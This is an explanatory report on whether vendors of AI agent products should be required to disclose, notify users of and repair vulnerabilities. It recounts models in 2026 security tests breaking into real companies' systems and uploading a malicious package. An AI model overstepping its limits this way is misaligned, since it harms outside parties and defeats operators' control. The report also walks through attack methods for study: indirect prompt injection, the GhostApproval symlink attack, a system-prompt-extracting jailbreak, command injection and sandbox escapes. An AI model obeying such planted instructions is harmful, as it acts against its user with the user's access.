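# Mandatory disclosure and recall for vulnerabilities in deployed AI agent products

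## AI agent products and the three duties under debate

An AI agent product is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as running commands, browsing websites, editing files or sending mail. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and many hold passwords and access rights, so a weakness in an agent can let an outsider act with the user's access. The vendor often learns of the weakness before its customers do. In the United States, a carmaker that learns of a defect in this way must by law report it, write to the owners and repair the cars free of charge. Whether agent vendors should have similar duties is three questions, because reporting a weakness, warning the people it exposes and repairing it are separate acts, each with its own drawbacks.

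### A coding assistant and its parts

Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical agent product. A developer starts it in the folder that holds a project's files (the repository) and asks it to fix the failing tests. In the example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the assistant runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. It uses each result to decide the next step, and a longer job can take dozens of steps. The assistant can do anything the developer could do from the command line.

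The model inside the agent cannot do any of this alone. A large language model takes in text and predicts what should follow. A separate program, called the harness, has to read the prediction, run the command and pass the output back. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison defines a coding agent as software that acts as a harness for a language model. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* lists the belief that the model executes tools directly as a common misunderstanding.

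Different people control the different parts, which matters as soon as somebody has to mend one of them. For Claude Code, going by the glossary that Anthropic publishes, the division is roughly this:

| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next action | The vendor trains and replaces it; the user picks among the models on offer |
| Harness | Runs the loop, keeps the memory, shows the approval prompts | The vendor writes it; on an installed copy the user or employer can decide when a new version goes in |
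| Tools | Edit files, run commands, search the web, reach outside services | The vendor supplies the basic set; users, employers and a project's own settings files can add more, often through MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents over a common standard, the Model Context Protocol) |
| Instructions | Tell the model how to behave and what the project requires | The vendor writes the basic text, which the user can extend or replace; users, employers and a project's contributors add instruction files |
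| Permissions | Settle which actions need a person's approval | The user chooses a mode; an employer can impose settings that the user cannot override |

The harness has a large effect on safety, even when the model stays the same. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents by putting a malicious configuration file in a repository and asking them to prepare the project for use. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the attack succeeded in 31.0% of runs under Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and in 17.1% under OpenCode, another harness. On a second task, the rates were 51.3% and 11.8%. So a company that supplies only the model cannot know how exposed a given product is, and may not be able to repair it.

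### Hosted and installed agents

A hosted agent runs on the vendor's servers, while an installed agent runs on the user's own machine. Many vendors sell both under one name. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex runs in isolated environments that OpenAI manages, and the command-line version runs on the developer's computer, where the operating system limits what it can access. Some cases are mixed. For example, a company can run Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own infrastructure.

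A vendor can fix a hosted agent for every user at once by replacing the faulty version, but an installed agent is fixed only when a new version reaches the machine. The standard installation of Claude Code updates itself in the background and uses the new version at the next start, but Anthropic lets users follow a channel that runs about a week behind or turn updates off. By default, copies installed through Homebrew, WinGet or the Linux package managers (tools that install and update programs) stay on the old version until someone upgrades them.

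Even an installed agent is partly hosted. Its harness runs on the laptop, but the model usually runs in a data centre, where the vendor can add defences without changing anything on the laptop. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, for example, Anthropic's servers scan tool results for suspicious content. But a faulty approval prompt in the harness remains until the harness is updated.

### Indirect prompt injection

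Hosted and installed agents share a weakness, indirect prompt injection, that older software does not have in this form. An attacker who has no access to the agent writes instructions into something the agent will later read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers solved by making the database treat outside text strictly as data. David C doubts that anyone will manage the same for language models, and advises designers to limit what an agent could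 do if an injection succeeds. Whether a successful injection counts as a vulnerability in the product is disputed.

Attacks of this kind do happen, but they are rare on the best count so far. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, code proposals and comments on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that project maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated jobs, and these agents often hold valuable access rights. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model obeyed 19% of them. No model obeyed any once the hidden comments were stripped out, which is the harness's job. The search covered only GitHub, so it doesn't measure how often attackers try the same thing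 through email or web pages.

Determined attackers succeed more often than these figures suggest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a prize competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to provoke, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to what happens in everyday use. Newer models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general test attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Even a rate that low can affect many people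 when a product has a large number of users. The case for legal duties therefore depends more on how much damage one successful attack can do than on how often attacks occur now.

### From discovery to installation

Many weaknesses in agents are unrelated to injection and are ordinary programming mistakes in the harness, which security teams have a settled routine for handling. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from an American centre that has coordinated such work since 1988, divides the routine into six phases: discovering the flaw, reporting it to the vendor, checking and ranking the report, preparing a fix, publishing, and deploying the fix on the systems in use. CERT/CC assigns the final phase, which the vendor does not control, to the deployer, the organisation that uses the product.

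A flaw in Claude Code shows how long repair and disclosure can take. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how a project's settings file could make the assistant run commands without separate approval from the developer. The researchers, from the security firm Check Point, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 July 2025. Anthropic completed the fix, a clearer warning, on 26 August and published an advisory (a public notice of a flaw and its remedy) three days later. The researchers withheld the full technical details until 25 February 2026, after reporting two more flaws in the same product. Anthropic fixed the second flaw in 19 days and the third in 61. OpenAI fixed a similar flaw in the command-line version of Codex in 13 days, according to the dates in Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI command injection vulnerability*. None of these fixes protected every customer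 immediately, because copies with updates switched off stayed exposed until someone upgraded them.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing it. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that publication is delayed because knowledge of a vulnerability helps attackers if the people running the software cannot yet protect themselves. The practice is a custom that depends on the vendor's cooperation.

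A published flaw often receives a CVE, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. Automatic scanners look for these identifiers in a company's software, and security teams use them to track what needs fixing. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that a researcher showed outsiders could hijack agents from all three companies through text on GitHub. The companies paid for the reports but issued neither CVEs nor advisories, so users still on older versions might never learn of the danger.

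The vehicle recall is much stricter. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), owners and dealers, and must provide a free remedy while NHTSA monitors the work. Owners get a letter that describes the defect, the risk and the remedy. *What does it mean when a manufacturer initiates a safety recall* explains that the remedy may be repair, replacement or repurchase. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* extends the duty to defects "governed by software".

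### Disclose, notify, remedy

A recall rolls three duties into one procedure. For agents they come apart.

The duty to disclose is owed to an authority or to the public. It is meant to prevent the harm that occurs when security teams do not know what to look for and rival vendors do not know that their products have the same vulnerability. Informing rival vendors matters more for agents than for most software. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 test scenarios and to several families of models, yet *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws rarely pass them on. Disclosure takes up the vendor's staff time and does some damage to its reputation. Publication also endangers customers who do not yet have the fix, since attackers read advisories too. A confidential report to an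 authority avoids most of that danger, which is one reason to treat it separately from publication. The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which have applied since September 2026, begin with vulnerabilities that attackers are already using.

The duty to notify is owed to the people whose machines, accounts or data the vulnerability exposed. They need to know because a fix does not undo what has already happened. The third flaw that Donenfeld and Vanunu found could send a developer's access key to an attacker, who could then reach files belonging to the developer's whole team. Fixing the flaw does not cancel a stolen key, so its owner has to know to cancel it. Users are also unlikely to discover an attack themselves. Contestants in the competition usually had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer, and they did so thousands of times.

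The cost of notice depends largely on whether the vendor can find these people. Carmakers combine their sales records with state vehicle registrations, as NHTSA describes, but agents have no such register. Anthropic has accounts for its direct customers. But a company can also use Claude Code through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Claude models work inside other firms' products, such as the code editor Cursor, so another company may hold the contact details Anthropic would need.

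The duty to remedy is owed to the product's users and, less directly, protects everyone whose data the agent handles. It targets attacks that continue after the vendor knows how to stop them. The vendor has to pay for engineers, testing and perhaps repairs to old versions it would rather not support. If the law goes as far as requiring forced updates, which the vendor applies without the user's separate consent, some of the burden moves to customers, who may have good reasons to refuse. Anthropic advises organisations that keep Claude Code on shared network storage to turn its updates off, because an upgrade from one machine can delete the program file that sessions on other machines are still using. If David C is right that indirect prompt injection has no complete cure, a duty to remedy could require vendors only to reduce the risk, for instance by limiting what the agent may do, as Codex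 already does by starting with network access off.

One can accept any one of these duties and reject the other two. Someone who thinks prompt injection can't be fixed may still want vendors to publish what they know about it, so that a hospital can decide whether to give an agent access to its records. If a vendor knows exactly which two hundred customers used a faulty connection to their email, private letters would let those customers change their passwords, while a public advisory might mostly help attackers. This argument fails with two million customers, because a letter to that many people is effectively public. And if a vendor fixes a hosted agent overnight and its logs show that nobody had exploited the flaw, one could fairly hold that it owed nothing more, although outsiders would have to take the vendor's word for what happened.

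A customer may also want disclosure without an immediate update. A bank that has tested and pinned one version of an agent, for example, may want every detail of a flaw early so that it can choose when to update. For car owners, notice and remedy are hard to separate, because somebody has to bring the car to the garage. But the vendor of an agent that updates itself can fix a defect without telling anyone there was one.

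## What counts as a vulnerability in an agent

A duty to disclose, notify or repair starts only when a product has the kind of fault the law describes. Lawmakers and security bodies have defined several such faults, calling them "vulnerability", "defect" and "flaw". The definitions overlap, but an agent can fall under only one of them.

### Four definitions side by side

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, bind the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, many of which are vendors that assign them for their own products. The European Union defines its terms in Article 3 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines the terms for American cars. Longpre and colleagues, who built the FLARE-AI reporting system, use "flaw" as their broadest term.

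| Definition | What it requires | Does it need an attacker? | What it leaves out for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (CVE rules) | A weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or conditions that allow a breach of a security policy | In practice, yes | Bad behaviour with no security impact; most ways round an imperfect filter |
| Vulnerability (CRA) | A weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit | Only for the narrower term "actively exploited" | Agents that people use only as a standalone web app |
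| Safety-related defect (US vehicle law) | A defect in performance, construction, a component or material that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | No | Stolen data, lost money, deleted files |
| Flaw (FLARE-AI) | Conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | No | Very little |

The second half of the CVE definition matters most for agents because it includes "behaviors" and covers "an explicit or implicit security policy". An agent's behavior can therefore count as a vulnerability even if the vendor never wrote down the policy it violates. Under other rules, an assigning organisation may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI, and it should assign one if it cannot decide after an honest effort.

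Under the CRA, a vulnerability is "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, and "actively exploited" once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own laptop therefore does not count as active exploitation. The term "cyber threat" comes from an earlier EU regulation, whose definition covers circumstances and events as well as deliberate acts. The law firm CMS, summarising the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, says the Act does not cover a standalone web app that people only open in a browser. A hosted agent of that kind can therefore have a serious weakness that is not a "vulnerability" governed by the Act.

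The statutory definition of a vehicle defect is nearly circular, so American courts have had to work out what it means. NHTSA (2016) summarised their decisions in a bulletin on automated driving technology. A part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, where "significant" means only more than trivial. Courts consider the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, the part's importance and the severity of the harm. When engineers know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA considers it a defect even if nothing has failed yet. This approach would suit agents fairly well, except that the safety half of the test concerns accidents and bodily harm. A legislature that borrowed the test would have to rewrite that half to cover harms without physical injury, such as an agent sending a firm's customer records to a stranger.

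Longpre and colleagues also define "hazard" and "vulnerability" almost identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They note that safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability". The disagreement over what to call agent faults is therefore partly a difference in vocabulary between two professions, but the choice has consequences once a statute adopts one of the words.

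### GhostApproval

In July 2026 the security firm Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which describes a weakness it had found in six coding assistants. The attack uses symbolic links, which are files that point to other files and have caused problems for Unix programmers for decades. The attacker publishes a repository with a file called project_settings.json, which is really a link to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the developer's computer. In the project's README, the attacker includes instructions to add a line to the settings file, and that line is the attacker's own key. When the developer asks the assistant to set up the project, the assistant follows the link and adds the key to the list, and the attacker can then log in without a password.

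Approval prompts should have stopped this, and they failed in different ways. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked about an edit to project_settings.json without naming the real target. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first and offered to undo the change afterwards, while Augment did not ask at all. The vendors' responses varied as much as the prompts:

| Product | Wiz reported it (2026) | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 | CVE |
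|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May, in language server 1.69.0 | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May | Google still assessing |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fixed on 5 June, in version 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged on 24 February; no fix announced | None |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June; no fix announced | None |
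| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 14 February | Rejected on 15 February | None |

Anthropic told Wiz that the attack fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a vendor commits to defending against. A user must confirm that a folder is trustworthy before Claude Code starts work in it, and in Wiz's scenario the user then approved the edit.

Accounts of what Anthropic did next differ. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reported only that Anthropic rejected Wiz's report. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* dates a new warning in Claude Code to around the time Wiz revealed its findings. Wiz's own page settles most of the disagreement. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards work out where a link leads and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. It also prints a statement sent on 7 July in which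 Anthropic says the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, after an internal review. If so, Anthropic did not add the warning in response to Wiz. However, Wiz lists version 2.1.42, a later release, beside the rejected report, and its screenshot shows a prompt with no warning. Wiz does not explain the discrepancy, but perhaps the early warning did not cover the case that Wiz tested.

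Anthropic's argument has some force, since a developer who runs a hostile project's tests is running the attacker's code anyway. But Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information, and here the prompt named the wrong file. In Claude Code's case, the model's reasoning had already identified the file as a system configuration file, but the harness hid this from the user. Wiz's argument is stronger, because a prompt for permission to edit one file implies a policy that the agent will edit only that file, and the CVE definition covers implicit policies.

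The rejection would be even harder to defend under vehicle law. A manufacturer is responsible for failures that result from foreseeable misuse, and NHTSA quotes a 1975 decision in which the court refused to limit the statute's protection to careful drivers. Developers who approve prompts without much thought are at least as foreseeable as drivers who skip maintenance.

The definitions also affect how many vulnerabilities are counted. Wiz gave the pattern one name, but under the CVE rules, products that do not share the faulty code should get separate identifiers, so the six assistants could account for six vulnerabilities. None counted as actively exploited under the CRA when ITPro wrote about them, because there was no evidence of real attacks.

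### Indirect prompt injection

Programmers can close the GhostApproval hole completely by having the product check where a link leads before it shows the prompt. Nobody has a comparable fix for indirect prompt injection. CyberScoop describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker plants instructions in an email. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads that email and sends a resignation message instead.

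OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published in December 2025, describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses in its browser agent. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and VentureBeat reports that the company acknowledged that even sophisticated defences cannot give deterministic guarantees. David C expressed the same doubt for the UK National Cyber Security Centre.

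Measured attack success rates have since fallen a long way, but not to zero on every test. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The CVE definition has no minimum success rate, so an attack that works only occasionally can qualify. Such flaws do receive identifiers. The prompt-injection entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 vulnerabilities, the latest from November 2026. But two CVE rules complicate the matter.

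Under one rule, getting past a defence that everyone knows to be imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. So if a malicious sentence gets past a filter meant to catch it, that is probably not a vulnerability in the filter. The rule leaves open whether the agent behind the filter has a vulnerability if it then follows a stranger's orders using the user's access.

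The other rule applies when a product inherits a weakness from a component it builds on. If the component can be used securely, each product that fails to do so gets its own identifier. Otherwise, one identifier covers them all. For agents, the component is a language model that cannot reliably separate instructions from data. If no safe use of such a model exists, the whole industry would share a single identifier, which would help nobody decide what to update. David C, however, advises limiting what an agent can do after a successful injection. If sensible limits count as a secure way to use the model, an agent that ships without them has a vulnerability of its own. This reading is more useful because it focuses on something the vendor can change.

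### Repeated attempts and the threshold for a defect

An attack's success rate per attempt is of little use without the number of attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | After 15 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
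|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 74% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% |

Cutting an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% means that an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps against someone who must email one accountant and can send perhaps a dozen messages before anyone notices. It helps less against someone who plants text on a popular web page, because thousands of agents may read it with no further effort from the attacker. Attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, or roughly 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent. At that rate, a million readings of a poisoned page would hijack about 1,300 agents.

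Independence is a strong assumption. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works every time and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a failed attack is useless, but whoever finds a working one succeeds immediately and can share it. The second case is also easier to repair, because a vendor can block a single reliable attack but has no specific attack to block when every attack occasionally works. The formula also doesn't account for real attackers learning from their failures.

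A limit on how often attacks can succeed before an agent counts as defective should specify the number of attempts. A simple ceiling of, say, 1% per attempt would pass a product that a patient attacker breaks into more often than not. The number should reflect how hard it is to make repeated attempts in the setting where people use the agent. The limit should also depend on the damage a successful attack could do. In one of the decisions that NHTSA cites, about carburettors that could set engines on fire, the court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large. By the same logic, an agent that can move money should have a lower limit than one that drafts replies for a person to check and send.

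NHTSA's rule about known causes would help less. Engineers know why prompt injection works, so under that rule every agent that reads outside text is already defective, and the decision depends entirely on whether the risk is unreasonable. Comparing an agent with similar products would work better. An agent that yields to 8.5% of attempts when a rival yields to 0.5%, as in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, looks defective, whatever the ideal rate is. But comparison would not identify a defect if every product were equally bad. The standard would also tighten as the best models improved, so an unchanged product could become defective. NHTSA has the same difficulty with cars.

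Verifying a fix also takes repeated testing. To show with 95% confidence that an attack now works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 attempts in a row without a success, or about 3,000 for a threshold of 0.1%. The attacks must also vary, because a model that has learned to refuse the published wording may still follow a paraphrase. If a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules allow the assigning organisation to treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier.

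Some repairs can prevent harm without lowering the injection success rate. If a vendor requires the user's approval before an agent sends mail, the injection may succeed as often as before, but the resignation message will stay in the drafts folder as long as the approval prompt accurately shows what is about to be sent. A rule that counted only the injection rate would give the vendor no credit for this repair, even though it protects the user better than another round of training.

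### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do something its maker has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon. No outsider takes over anyone's access. Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw clearly includes jailbreaks, since the output breaks a safety policy. The CVE rules mostly exclude them, because failures of imperfect defences such as refusal training should not normally count, and forbidden text on the user's own screen has no obvious effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Google draws a similar line in its reward programme for AI vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues found that the programme accepts three of the four types of prompt attack it defines and sends reports of prohibited content to other channels.

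A jailbreak counts as a vulnerability when it gives the user access to something they are not entitled to. The November 2026 entry in CIRCL's list concerns OpsTree REMS, a product with a chat assistant. Logged-in users could type instructions that made the assistant ignore its rules and reveal its hidden system prompt. The technique was an ordinary jailbreak, but it disclosed confidential text, and the flaw received a CVE. A company's internal agent presents the same issue on a larger scale. If an employee can talk it into opening salary files that they have no right to see, the company's access control is broken.

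"Jailbreak" is therefore a poor trigger for any legal duty. If vendors had to report every successful jailbreak as a vulnerability, they would report many cases in which a user got a rude poem, making serious cases, such as those involving salary files, hard to find. Vehicle law offers only limited help because the foreseeable misuse that counts against a carmaker is ordinary carelessness, such as poor maintenance, rather than a deliberate effort to defeat a safeguard.

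### Break-ins without an attacker

The cases so far all involve someone acting with bad intentions or at least breaking the rules, but in 2026 several companies reported harm that involved no such person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported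 in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. ITPro traces the misconfigurations in the Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic cases to a testing firm, Irregular.

Two things went wrong, and they fall differently under the definitions. The first was the faulty test set-up, which was not a product on sale. The CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available. The second was the models' readiness to attack, which is a trait of the model and may well be present in the version that customers use. It would become a familiar kind of vulnerability if an outsider could trigger it, for instance by hiding a note on a web page that tells the agent it is in a simulation. No outsider triggered it in the reported cases.

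The CRA fits awkwardly too. The models' conduct was not an actively exploited vulnerability in the agent, because no malicious actor exploited the agent. The Act has a separate term for incidents that affect a product's security, which requires no attacker, but it concerns the product's ability to protect data and functions, and in these tests the harm fell on other companies' systems. The weaknesses in the software that the models broke into were certainly exploited without the owner's permission, but the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability does not settle whether an agent that nobody told to attack a real company is a "malicious actor".

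Vehicle law does not require an attacker, since brakes can fail without sabotage. NHTSA treats certain failures, including loss of control of the vehicle, as safety-related even if they are likely to cause few injuries. An agent that leaves the boundary its operators set is a plausible counterpart to a vehicle that goes out of control, although the requirement of bodily danger would still exclude it. Under the FLARE-AI definitions, the models' behaviour is a flaw and each break-in is an incident. A statute that covers only "vulnerabilities" would probably miss these cases, even though the companies whose systems the models entered had as much reason to want to know as the victims of a deliberate attack.

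### Whether agents need a category of their own

Some security companies want a new category for AI faults. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that existing systems for sharing vulnerability information assume flaws that a patch or a change of settings can resolve, whereas attacks on models exploit how models process information. Zafran complains that AI-specific problems take longer to fix once discovered because they lack identifiers like CVEs. The CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results" when its AI working group asked members which sample cases deserved an identifier.

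The opposing view is that only the broken security property matters. If a stranger can send mail from someone's account, it makes no difference to the account's owner whether the stranger stole a password or persuaded the agent to send it. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVEs for software in its field, applies a test of this kind that does not consider the mechanism. The product must be publicly released, an attacker must be able to trigger the issue, and the issue must meaningfully affect security and violate a security property that the system is designed to enforce. NVIDIA takes a compatible position, arguing that the real vulnerabilities are usually in the frameworks and applications around a model, and that a CVE for an individual model is usually the wrong scope. The CVE Board (2025) heard a similar view from its working group, which was drafting guidance on when prompt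 injection and other AI flaws should get identifiers.

For faults that an attacker can use, the second view is stronger. GhostApproval relied on a technique that predates most of the companies it affected, and putting it in a special AI category would have separated it from decades of relevant experience. The CVE rules call for an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so faults without a complete fix can also be recorded. Prompt injection records need information that conventional ones lack, such as the success rate, the number of attempts and what the attacker knew. These could be added as fields to the existing record format, with severity scores adjusted to match.

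But the property test depends on who states the property. If a condition refers to what a system is "designed to enforce", a vendor can design the system to enforce less and then call an attack out of scope. Anthropic made this kind of argument in its reply to Wiz. A legal definition could close much of this loophole by judging the product against what its prompts, settings and advertising lead a reasonable user to expect.

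The test also does not cover the break-ins during testing, because no attacker was involved to satisfy its second condition. Only a wider term such as "flaw" covers them, but "other undesirable effects" could include almost any disappointing output, so a duty to publish every flaw would be unworkable. A duty to report privately when an agent has entered a system without permission, whether or not anyone told it to, would be much narrower and would cover all the 2026 cases.

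## What vendors disclose when nothing compels them

Until the CRA's reporting duties began to apply in September 2026, agent vendors largely decided for themselves whether to disclose a flaw. Nearly all the evidence on their behaviour comes from before that date. Many vendors accept reports from outside researchers, pay for them and fix the flaw, but they tell their customers about it much less often.

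### Channels for incoming reports

The largest study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), looks at what vendors invite researchers to report. It covers 264 companies from the AI product lists of the research firm Gartner. The team looked for a way to report a vulnerability to each company on its website, on platforms that run bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and in the standard file where a website can list its security contact. They found none for 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% took reports without paying, and the remaining 8% offered little more than an email address.

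Only 48 companies, or 18%, addressed AI risks in their policies. The percentages for particular attacks therefore rest on very small numbers, because Piao and colleagues could count only the policies that named the attack at all:

| Type of flaw | Policies that name it | Policies that accept it | Share of those naming it | Share of all 264 vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% | 3.4% |
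| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% | 3.4% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% | 3.8% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% | 1.1% |

Among vendors whose policies mention prompt injection, 71% accept reports of it. Counting the 250 that don't mention it, the share falls to 3.8%, though the share that would accept such a report in practice is probably well above that. Cursor's policy, for example, didn't mention AI, yet Cursor had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent.

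Vendors were most willing to accept flaws defined by the security property they break, such as access to another customer's data. They were also keen to hear about model extraction, probably because the vendor is the victim. Google excluded jailbreaks, arguing that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

Piao and colleagues classify the vendors as proactive, silent or restrictive. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) explain how to report AI flaws, although eight of them, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct these reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 silent vendors (44%) have a reporting channel but give no guidance on AI. The 103 restrictive vendors (39%) are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports.

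The study covers written policies up to August 2025, and companies may accept more than they promise. Ten companies ran private programmes whose terms outsiders can't see. More fundamentally, a reporting channel only brings information into the company, so a vendor can have an excellent one without ever telling customers anything.

### What agent developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Eighteen had a bounty or disclosure programme, a share close to that in Piao and colleagues' much broader sample. But the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent and not just the model inside it. According to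 the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and of these only the four with such system cards disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

The index has eight entries on safety for each agent, 240 in all, and 135 of them are empty. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI have information in one. Agents sold to businesses have the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, even though many of them work directly in customer databases.

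Staufer and colleagues used public documents and ran no tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies replied in substance. An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public, and some vendors may share test results privately with business customers. The index is good evidence that developers publish little about testing. It doesn't count advisories, so it is only indirect evidence of what developers do when they learn of a specific flaw.

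Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, four of them run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and the rest by security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure, eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, and three accepted anonymous reports. Although three of the four developer-run systems allowed both disclosure and coordination, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make reports public or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

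The forms add to the difficulty. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53, so a researcher who wants to warn several organisations has to prepare a different report for each. On most forms, the researcher can give only the model's name or has to add further details as free text. The model's name is often the wrong information for an agent, since the fault may lie in a harness that another company wrote. Longpre and colleagues surveyed the most discussed systems rather than a random sample, and they had a system of their own to offer as the remedy.

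### The Black Hat Asia tally

Policies and forms show what vendors say they will do, but sending them real flaws and seeing what they publish is more revealing. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this for most of the well-known coding agents. They presented the results in *Bad Vibes* at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026.

One group of flaws involved command injection. A coding agent usually has a list of harmless commands it may run without asking, and in these attacks an attacker hides a forbidden command inside a permitted one. The two researchers reported 26 such flaws in 16 tools. Seven of the flaws had CVEs, but five of those were only reserved, meaning the number had been set aside but the public record did not yet exist. A customer who searched the CVE list on the day of the talk could have found only two of the flaws, both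 in Claude Code. Ten of the 16 tools had no CVE.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman also reported flaws that let agents write to files they should not touch, and flaws that let them escape the sandbox, the restricted area in which an agent's commands run. Adding these to the command injections gives the following totals for the six products with the most reports:

| Product | Reports | CVEs, including reserved ones |
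|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity (Google) | 5 | 0 |

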